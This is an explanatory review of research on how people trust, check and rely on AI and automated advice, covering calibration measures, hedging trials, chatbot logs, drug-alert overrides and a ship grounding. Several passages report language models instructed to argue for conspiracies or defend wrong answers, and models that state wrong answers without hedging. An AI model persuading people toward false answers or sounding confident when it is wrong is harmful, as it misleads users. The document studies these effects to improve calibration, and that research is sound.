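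People's trust in an AI is a poor sign that its advice is accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people reported more trust in AI after an LLM argued for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one.

### Why the gaps run in opposite directions

Participants in Experiment 1 followed an adviser even though they said they would not rely on it. In the donation experiment, participants praised the adviser, but it hardly affected them. Several differences between the two designs could explain the contrast.

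| Feature | Quiz with an always-wrong adviser | Donation decision |
|---|---|---|
| Person's starting point | Almost no idea of the answer | A planned amount that reflects her own values |
| What the adviser did | Always disagreed on the last question | Usually supported the plan |
| The adviser's instructions | Persuade the participant | Discuss the decision |
| Evidence about the adviser | Four errors, each confirmed by feedback | No feedback, and no objectively right answer |
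| Consequence of the decision | None | Real money, if the participant won |
| Measure of behaviour | Any switch between two answers | Average amount given |

Participants in the quiz had little reason to defend their first answer and nothing to lose by changing it. A slight shift in belief can reverse a choice between two options, so a moderately persuasive argument could lead many of them to switch. The feedback, however, gave them a clear reason to rate the adviser badly.

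In the donation experiment, participants already knew how much they wanted the money, and even a well-informed adviser could not correct them on that. The LLM had few chances to change their minds because it mostly agreed with them. It wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. Its long, polite and factual answers gave participants reasons to rate it highly, and no feedback could show that it had been wrong.

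The experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which differences matter most. Researchers could test the role of agreement by having an LLM advise each participant in one group to donate £20 more than planned, and endorse the plans of participants in another. If the first group gave more, agreement would be the likelier explanation for the original result. Researchers could also pay quiz participants for correct answers to see whether people still follow an adviser with a bad record.

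### Agreeing with the reasons but not the conclusion

Someone can accept an adviser's analysis and still reject its conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues tried to separate the two with 121 people in the United States and Britain. They used a questionnaire to find which values each person put first, such as caring for friends or personal success. Each person then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers and chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

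One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who put friends above success, the advisers would reply as follows:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches both | Go to the party | Being there shows care | 31% |
| Matches the decision only | Go to the party | It will help your reputation | 29% |
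| Matches the reasons only | Stay home and prepare | Not overextending yourself helps the friendship last | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people who seek advice may value an alternative to their preferred option if the adviser argues from values they share. But the results could also arise if participants ignored the reasons and chose any adviser that recommended what they wanted to do. Two of the three advisers always recommended the option that the person's values favoured, and only the third recommended the other option. If participants wanted the other option in 40% of cases, they would choose the third adviser 40% of the time and each of the other two 30% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened.

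Participants could well have preferred the other option that often. The researchers inferred preferred decisions from the values questionnaire rather than asking participants what they would do, and someone who cares most about friends might still stay home before an important presentation. The reasons may also have been hard to tell apart. When other readers checked the replies, they usually identified the value behind a single reply, but when they compared two replies with the same recommendation, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.0 out of 5.

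A fourth adviser that recommended the other option for the other value would remove this imbalance. Researchers could also ask people to make their own decision first, then ask separately how sound they find each adviser's reasoning and whether they would follow its recommendation.

The second half of the study gives clearer evidence about willingness. Participants imagined six new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. For each, they chose one adviser to consult and one to act for them, and they could refuse all three advisers. They refused 12% of the time when choosing an adviser to consult and 38% of the time when choosing one to act for them. The advisers and tasks were the same for both choices, so a lower opinion of the advisers' reasoning is unlikely to explain the difference.

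Decision theory gives a good reason for this reluctance. A person can ignore bad advice, but she may not be able to take back a message that an AI system has already sent. For example, letting the system reply to an apology might save her 5 minutes if it does well but leave her with 60 minutes of repair if it does badly. She should then allow it only if she is more than about 92% confident that it will do well (60 ÷ 65). She needs much less confidence to consult it, because she can still reject what it suggests.

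When participants chose advisers for new tasks, they no longer favored the one that matched only their reasons, and they did not consistently prefer any other. However, they could not see how the advisers would handle these tasks, so they had to rely on their impressions from the dilemmas. People who held some values much more strongly than others were also more likely to refuse help with consulting or drafting messages.

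### Long use and high stakes

In the quiz experiments, each participant had five conversations in one session, averaging 1.2 minutes each in Experiment 1. Jones and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they do not know how many people later changed their minds again. Maier and colleagues studied a single conversation. People who use a chatbot for months may learn which topics it handles badly or get used to accepting its answers.

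The quiz advisers were also unusual because the researchers had told them to defend wrong answers. An LLM that is wrong without such instructions might be less persuasive, or might correct itself when someone objects. Even the LLM in the first three experiments sometimes stopped defending the wrong answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubled daily and filled its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full. When the LLM was told to argue for day 5, which is wrong, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

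None of the three studies involved high stakes. Quiz participants earned nothing for correct answers, the donation mattered only if the participant won the lottery, and the choices about letting an adviser act were hypothetical. The best evidence on stakes comes from *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could decline to answer the questions, which were difficult and chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong.

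Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. If both are shares of all the questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy and penalized errors, people followed the AI less, answered more accurately and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without AI. These incentives were small payments, which may be a poor guide to decisions about health or safety.

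Longer use would help people judge an adviser only if they discovered its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers 5% of questions wrong and a user can check one answer in ten. Over 200 questions, she will get about 10 wrong answers and discover about one of them.

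## Trials of ways to improve calibration

Researchers have tried to help people use automated advice better by slowing them down, showing them the system's confidence level, explaining how it reached its recommendation and telling them to be sceptical. Several of these methods changed how much people trusted a system or how often they followed it, but fewer made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

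### What helped and what did not

In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis sorted the influences that researchers had studied by their effect on appropriate reliance.

| Effect | Influences |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing, second opinions, deductive explanations, cognitive effort |
| Negative | Task difficulty, a poor impression of the system, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
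| None | Explanations by example, explanations that list important features, showing the AI's uncertainty |

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them wait for it or give their own answer first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* describes it as a possible way to reduce over-reliance, though it takes effort. People are more willing to make that effort when a mistake would matter. Raees and Papangelis give the example of checking an email to one's boss, as opposed to judging the mood of a tweet.

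Most of the reviewed studies had participants answer before seeing the advice, so even their comparison groups had to think first. Cognitive forcing might therefore make more difference in ordinary use.

A second opinion can show people which advice to doubt. Suppose two scout robots are each right about 80% of buildings and make independent errors. They agree on 68% of buildings, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so their human partner knows which buildings to check herself. If both robots have the same faulty camera, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be much weaker evidence that they are right.

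The review is a rough guide at best. Its table gives no effect sizes, and the entry for showing uncertainty is based on one study. The studies also defined appropriate reliance differently. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, who may have had no way to use a warning that the AI was unsure. An experienced firefighter who hears that a robot is unsure about a gas reading might know how to check the reading.

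### Accepting less or choosing better

If an intervention makes people reject more wrong advice, they may have become better at spotting errors, or they may simply be rejecting more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people separate signals from noise, measures these changes separately. Applied to advice, it uses two scores:

d′ = z(acceptance rate for right advice) − z(acceptance rate for wrong advice)

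readiness to accept = ½ × [z(acceptance rate for right advice) + z(acceptance rate for wrong advice)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. (Textbooks usually reverse the sign of the second score and call it the criterion, c.)

Suppose one partner accepts 98% of a robot's right reports and 90% of its wrong ones, while another accepts 65% and 35%. Both have a d′ of 0.77, so on the theory's assumptions they are equally good at telling right reports from wrong ones, even though the second seems far more discerning. The first is much more willing to accept reports of either kind. Which partner does better depends on how often the robot is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

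### When stated machine confidence can help

A machine's stated confidence can improve decisions only if it tends to be higher when the machine is right, and if people have a better option when it is low. Suppose a robot assesses 80% of buildings correctly. Half of its reports state high confidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half state low confidence and are right 65% of the time. If a partner who is right 75% of the time on her own follows the robot's high-confidence reports and otherwise uses her own judgment, she will be right 85% of the time.

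But the buildings that are hard for the robot may also be hard for her. If smoke reduces her accuracy to 60% in the low-confidence half, she should follow the robot every time, and knowing its confidence will not make her more accurate. Knowing its confidence could still help if she has another option, such as waiting for the smoke to clear.

In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people an AI system's confidence in each recommendation. According to the summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI. The faulty scout robot's confidence messages were more useful because people could put on protective gear when its confidence was low.

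One of the two ways researchers check a machine's confidence is to calculate its expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a robot is correct in 70% of the reports it gives with 90% confidence and 55% of those it gives with 60% confidence, the gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points. If both groups are the same size, the error is 12.5 points, or 0.125.

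The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A robot that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has no calibration error, but its AUC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

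Improving calibration may do little to improve the AUC. Poelitz and colleagues studied the language model GPT-4.1 on a puzzle task in which it chose the right piece 53% of the time. The probabilities it assigned to its choices averaged 97%, with a calibration error of 0.44. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be right, its confidence in its choices averaged 55% and the error fell to 0.15. The AUC stayed at about 0.65, so the new figures were hardly more useful for identifying the model's mistakes.

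### What models know and what people think they know

Chatbot users do not normally see the probabilities behind an answer, so they have to judge it from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users lose as a result. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from one of three models, then estimated the chance that each answer was right, which is a direct measure of confidence in an analysis.

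The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident when the wording was more certain, as they should be. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

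The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They selected the ratings in which the two happened to match and did not run a new experiment. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which of the other three is correct. The better-matched wording would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up, ask an expert or leave the question blank.

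### How often models hedge

Matched wording depends on models hedging in the right places, which they often fail to do. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models did not hedge 75% of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but models hedged so few of their mistakes that their wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

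Asking a model to give its confidence as a number may not improve calibration. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on questions where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a score, usually the maximum of 5.

Models also differ in how often they ask for clarification, and newer ones do not always ask more. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of turns, the later GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. Vague instructions made all three models less certain. Adding pieces that resembled the right one caused many more errors, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed because the models tended to settle on a single lookalike. A person relying on the models' hedges would therefore get little warning of these errors.

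### A trial of uncertainty wording

Poelitz and colleagues tested how people respond to hedges by showing 210 people in Britain recorded conversations from the puzzle task. In each conversation, a person described a piece, and GPT-4.1 chose a piece and replied. Participants estimated the chance that the model had chosen correctly, rated how confident it sounded and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction.

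Each participant saw one of five versions of the message. The first was the original, which was often vague. The second added a precise description of the chosen piece. The third and fourth added hedges to this description. In the third, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth, they hedged wherever the model's stated beliefs showed high uncertainty. The fifth showed the original message with the puzzle board. The d′ and readiness scores in the table are calculated from each group's average acceptance rates.

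| Version | Estimated chance of being right | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | d′ | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Precise description | 67% | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves | 56% | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Description, hedges from model's uncertainty | 62% | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
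| Original message, visible board | 54% | 65% | 30% | 0.90 | −0.07 |

The two kinds of hedge made people about equally reluctant to accept moves, but only the well-placed hedges came with high discrimination between right and wrong moves. The model's own uncertainty was a poor basis for placing hedges. Of the 42 moves it marked, 69% were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all moves. Acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged.

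Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges like the model's can do more harm than good. The model's hedges clearly worked less well than the well-placed ones, but their difference from the description alone was not statistically significant, so the trial did not establish that they do harm. Any harm would also depend on how often the AI is right. At the acceptance rates in the table, replacing the plain description with the version using the model's hedges would reduce appropriate responses from 56% to 54% in this trial, where most moves were wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, appropriate responses would fall from 75% to 59%.

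The plain description worked without any hedge because people could compare it with the instruction. If the instruction was for a pink spiral and the reply described a blue one, the mistake was obvious. The description lowered people's estimates of how likely the move was to be right but didn't change how confident the AI sounded to them, so they evidently judged the two separately.

Even the best-informed group was overconfident, estimating a 54% chance that a move was right when only 36% of moves were. Participants only reported what they would do, so the acceptance rates measure willingness to act, not reliance.

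### Showing uncertainty in more detail

A long answer can contain both facts and guesses, so a single confidence figure may not show which parts are guesses. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays with 192 Americans who answered eight hard medical questions. An AI model's answer to each question came with either no uncertainty figures, one figure for the whole answer, one for each reasoning step, or one for each word. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

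None of the displays detectably improved accuracy or changed confidence in the AI's answers. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, but not more selectively. They agreed 89% of the time when it was right, compared with 83% without figures, and 57% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 52%.

Figures for each reasoning step had a different effect. People agreed with the AI about as often as without them, but clicked on its links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the figures to judge the answer instead of checking it elsewhere. That would be a sensible way to save effort if the figures were reliable, but people's accuracy doesn't show that they were. The displays also differed in their graphics and in how they calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all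 of these differences.

Small changes in wording can also affect reliance. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Explanations and trust

Developers often add explanations to AI systems, hoping to increase trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied widely between studies, so the average may not apply to any particular kind of explanation.

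Even a strong correlation between explanations and trust would not show that explanations improve calibration. Suppose explanations raise people's trust by one point both in a robot that is right 95% of the time and in one that is right 60% of the time. If people already trusted the second robot too much, the explanations make their calibration worse. A good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Atf and Lewis quote researchers who point out that understandable models can create distrust, because people can see whether the model is trustworthy. Atf and Lewis's analysis did not separate accurate systems from inaccurate ones.

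In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their decisions or on their ratings of how much they relied on the AI. Confidence averaged 5.8 out of 7 without explanations, 5.8 when people saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty and 5.7 when they saw reasons for its verdict. People were somewhat more confident when the AI expressed high certainty, so its stated certainty affected their confidence more than the explanations did.

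### Transparency at two levels of reliability

Explanations are more useful when people can check them against something else. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one vehicle after accounting for hazards on the map, such as thunderstorms, but it sometimes missed a hazard or miscalculated its effect. The aid worked properly on 65% of missions for some participants and on 90% for others.

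All participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much each had changed the score. If the aid missed a hazard, no symbol for it appeared in this extra information, and participants could notice the omission by checking the map.

The researchers counted a "hit" when someone accepted a correct recommendation and rightly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. The hit rate was 94% with the extra information and 88% without it. Most of the benefit went to people with the less reliable aid. Those who saw the extra information made correct decisions faster, taking 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.

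The extra information did not help people reject wrong recommendations. With the more reliable aid (90%), people rejected 65% of these when they had the extra information and 67% when they did not. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked less because the aid was usually right. Checking less can be a reasonable way to save time, but people may then not read the display when it would expose an error. The evidence is limited because this aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and on some of those it still chose the right vehicle.

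The extra information did not detectably change trust scores, although people used the aid better. Measuring trust alone would have missed this improvement. However, the hit rate combines accepting advice with diagnosing errors in the information behind it, so part of the improvement may have been in diagnosis alone.

### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning is easier to add than a new display, and many chatbots already carry one. Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a warning in four experiments with 131 people in total, reported in *Interacting with fallible AI*. Participants sorted 216 images, first alone and then in a later session with advice from a supposed AI. In two experiments they sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out, and in the other two, real and AI-generated pictures.

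Before the second session, the researchers told everyone that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They encouraged one group to use its advice. They told the other group that people can often sense an AI's errors, and advised them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to about 45%, and then recovered.

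Peters and Scharlau used signal detection theory to measure how well people sorted the images with and without advice. Their d′ therefore measures skill at sorting, not at judging advice. To study reliance, they compared how d′ changed when the advice was right and when it was wrong. If the warning had worked, the sceptical group would have gained as much as the other group from right advice and lost less from wrong advice.

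Right advice helped the sceptical group slightly less than the other group, raising d′ by 1.4 compared with 1.5. Wrong advice reduced d′ by 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The paper's abstract reports that the instruction worsened performance, but its discussion describes no overall change, with a small tendency to worsen. The discussion fits the data better, because advice overall raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. One of the four experiments suggested a benefit from the instruction.

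The published acceptance rates make it possible to apply signal detection theory to the advice itself.

| Instruction | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the advice | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Stay sceptical | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | 0.45 |

Telling people to be sceptical barely changed either score. They were hardly more likely to reject advice, and no better at knowing which advice to reject. This is unsurprising, because the instruction gave them no new information about which advice was wrong.

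Peters and Scharlau see a parallel with disclaimers on chatbots. They cite one study in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to the answers, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. Reminding people when they make a decision may therefore work better than warning them once.

### How to test an intervention

A good test has to measure confidence, decisions and trust separately, and include enough wrong advice to show whether people can spot it.

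1. **Set the stakes.** Suppose protective gear costs 10 minutes and entering a dangerous building without it costs 40. If gear gives full protection, participants should leave it off only when they are more than 75% confident in an all-clear. A threshold in this range gives changes in confidence a chance to affect decisions.
2. **Assign people at random.** One group gets the robot's plain reports and another gets the same reports with the intervention. If the intervention is a confidence message, a third group should get messages placed at random, to show whether people respond to the information or merely to the doubt.
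3. **Record a first decision in only half of each group.** This allows researchers to calculate switch rates. The other half shows whether the intervention still works when people have not had to think first.
4. **Ask about confidence after the report.** Before deciding about the gear, participants give the chance that this report is right. A random subset skips the question.
5. **Record the decision, then reveal the outcome only if real users would learn it.** Outcome feedback teaches people about the robot, so giving more of it than they would normally get could hide or exaggerate the intervention's effect.
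6. **Measure trust at the end of each block of buildings.** Asking earlier in the block could encourage people to make decisions that match their ratings.

Each participant needs to see several wrong reports for a trial to measure how often people accept wrong advice. If 12 of 60 reports are wrong and this rate varies widely between people, detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take roughly 90 people per group. The main groups in several of these trials had about half that many.

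Researchers should decide in advance how they will interpret the results.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Trust rises, with no change in confidence or decisions | A better opinion of the robot, not better calibration |
| People accept fewer right and wrong reports, and d′ stays the same | More caution, which helps only if they were too ready to accept |
| Confidence moves closer to actual reliability, but its AUC stays the same | Better calibration on average, with no better idea of which reports are wrong |
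| Calibration error falls and AUC rises | Better calibration, and better recognition of individual errors |
| d′ rises and people lose less time overall | Better decisions |

A fall in calibration error together with a rise in AUC is the strongest evidence of better calibration. Even then, people may make the same decisions if their confidence stays on the same side of the threshold for acting on the advice.

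Researchers should then repeat the test with people who do the job and with a kind of error the intervention was not designed to reveal, such as a broken gas sensor if the first test used a faulty camera.

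## Observation of people using automated advice outside the laboratory

When people use automated advice at work or at home, researchers usually have only a record of what people did, such as a chat log, a hospital's prescribing data or a ship's logbook. These records reflect real stakes and habits, but nobody measured trust at the time, and often nobody knows whether the advice was right. In a trial, researchers can ask people how much they trust an aid and control how often it is wrong.

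### Checking and challenging chatbots

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines 98,007 conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes. Some users had shared their conversations publicly, and others had agreed to let researchers collect them. The researchers paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message, then had a language model sort the 489,283 pairs. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The model labelled these responses as checking (such as "What is your source?"), challenging (saying the answer was wrong or proposing a different one) or accepting (carrying on without doing either).

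Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. The true rate could be higher or lower because the labels are imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels, and 81% of the accepting labels that they examined. The researchers did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often users in the publicly shared conversations checked or challenged an answer with a given feature than one without it. The figures control for topic, chatbot, answer length and how far the conversation had gone.

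| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a request | +4.5 | +13.0 |
| Disclaimer | +2.1 | +8.6 |
| Visible reasoning | +2.0 | +5.6 |
| Uncertain wording | +0.6 | +0.8 |

These features did not necessarily cause the responses. Someone who challenges a refusal may want the chatbot to do what they asked, without doubting any fact. Uncertain wording made little difference, although in Poelitz and colleagues' trial, hedges made people much less willing to accept an AI's moves. Chatbot users may have seen hedges so often that they stopped noticing them, or they may have responded by looking up the answer elsewhere.

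The task predicted users' responses better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well. In a tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users checked or challenged about 71% of the answers or more. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than help with writing (5%). One likely reason is that a person who runs a chatbot's code soon finds out whether it works.

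A chat log does not show what users believed or what they did outside the chat. Suppose someone asks what dose of a medicine to take, reads the answer and then asks how to store the medicine. The model would label this as accepting, even if she had looked up the dose on another website or decided not to take the medicine. If she had closed the chat after the first answer, the study would have left that answer out because no message followed it. Another user might ask "Are you sure?" and then follow the advice anyway.

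The rate of checking is also a poor measure of distrust. In conversations they had agreed to share with researchers, users checked or challenged 20% of answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and 35% from GPT-4o, a later and more capable model. Users might have trusted GPT-4o less, but they might also have given it harder tasks or learned to question chatbots more. Since the researchers did not know which answers were right, they could not tell whether users of either model were checking too little.

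### Students who trust teachers more but ask AI

Interviews can reveal some of the reasons for people's choices that logs leave out. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, researchers interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students thought aloud as they chose between pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a human source and one from an AI system. The researchers first hid the sources, then labelled them correctly in one round and swapped the labels in another.

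Students said they trusted teaching assistants because the assistants knew the subject and had seen where students struggle. But they avoided asking them for help for fear of looking incompetent or being a bother. They expected AI systems to make things up and do mathematics badly, yet used them often. One student said that he could check the AI's answers "privately without anyone judging me" and that he used it more than he probably should.

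The researchers conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, that reliance depends on convenience and social drawbacks, and that trust and reliance may be independent. The interviews support the claim of independence less well than the other two, because students can use the source they trust less and still be influenced by how much they trust it.

For example, suppose a student thinks a teaching assistant is right 95% of the time and an AI system 80% of the time. A wrong answer would waste an hour, and she would give up 20 minutes to avoid the embarrassment of asking a person. Her average loss is equivalent to 23 minutes if she asks the assistant (0.05 × 60 + 20) and 12 minutes if she asks the AI (0.2 × 60), so she should ask the AI, although she trusts it less. If her confidence in the AI fell to 60%, her average loss from asking it would rise to 24 minutes, and she should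 ask the assistant. Even at 80% confidence in the AI, she should ask the assistant if a wrong answer would waste more than about two and a quarter hours.

The study included only eight students from one field, so it can identify reasons for using AI but cannot estimate how common they are. It also relied on students' own accounts of how much they used each source. The paper does not report how often they used either, or analyse the choices and confidence ratings the researchers collected during the comparisons. The researchers suggest giving students anonymous ways to ask for human help. If fear of judgment is a major reason for using AI, this should lead students to ask teaching assistants more often without changing how much they trust either source.

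### Doctors who override safety alerts

Prescribing software in hospitals and clinics warns doctors about possible dangers, such as two drugs that interact badly. Doctors can accept the alert by changing the prescription, or override it and continue. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of drug interaction alerts and found that doctors overrode 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

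Many overrides are good decisions, so they don't necessarily show that doctors distrust the software. For instance, an alert may warn about a drug combination that the patient has taken safely for years. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An earlier review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), covered 23 studies of several kinds of alert. This table shows results from one of those studies, in which a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged overrides by doctors treating outpatients.

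| Alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 77% | 92% |
| Dose for a patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but reviewers thought nearly all the allergy overrides were right and nearly all the kidney overrides were wrong. The override rate alone would not have shown this difference.

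Judgments of appropriateness also vary between studies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices in the same years, 2009 to 2011. Its reviewers judged 68% of interaction alert overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. However, they sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. The practices had screened out many unimportant alerts, which should have made appropriate overrides rarer, so the reviewers may have used more lenient criteria.

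Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason they gave was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). In about 60% of overrides, doctors said they would follow the recommendation while still prescribing the drug. These were only stated intentions, and some doctors may have picked the quickest option on the screen.

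Even the share of appropriate overrides can make careless decisions look good, because it depends on how often alerts signal real danger. Two doctors might each receive 100 alerts, of which 15 matter, and override 80.

| | Selective doctor | Doctor who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Important alerts accepted | 12 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Unimportant alerts overridden | 77 of 85 | 68 of 85 |
| Share of overrides that are appropriate | 96% | 85% |

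The second doctor overrides 12 of the 15 important alerts, but 85% of their overrides are still appropriate. To tell the two doctors apart, researchers need to know how many of the important alerts each one overrode.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that doctors miss the ones that matter. Researchers call this alert fatigue and often use the override rate as a sign of it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that 10 reported override rates but only 3 reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. They propose looking instead for a lasting fall in doctors' appropriate responses from their own earlier level.

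That measure would show a decline in doctors' decisions but not what they thought of the alerts. A tired doctor might dismiss an alert unread and still believe the software is usually right. Newton (2026) describes alert fatigue as a matter of degree that varies with mood, experience and time of day, and recommends asking clinicians about it as well.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Doctors who override alerts are not complying with warnings. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made the opposite kind of mistake by relying on all-clears, carrying on because their equipment reported nothing wrong. On 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

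The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. In a letter of recommendations, the NTSB (1997) explained that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating a position from speed and heading. It no longer corrected for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west of its route. The ship sailed on like this for more than 33 hours. (Lee and See give the time as 24 hours.)

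The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the receiver chirped for one second in total when it switched modes. From then on, its small screen showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" to indicate that it had no valid satellite position. All the watch officers said they knew what these letters meant but had not noticed them. Nobody had connected the receiver to an external alarm. Meanwhile, the map on the radar screen showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned route.

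The autopilot had its own check, which also failed. It calculated a position from the ship's speed and heading, and would have sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now using the same kind of information, so the two positions agreed even though both were wrong.

The officers had several ways to discover the error:

- **A second receiver.** The ship also carried Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land. It showed the correct position after the grounding, but officers plotted the ship's course from GPS alone. The second officer said he did not normally use Loran-C to check the GPS.
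- **Buoys.** The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy on the route and assumed that it was the buoy, although glare prevented him from seeing it. It was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had.
- **Lookouts.** They reported a yellow light, then red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.
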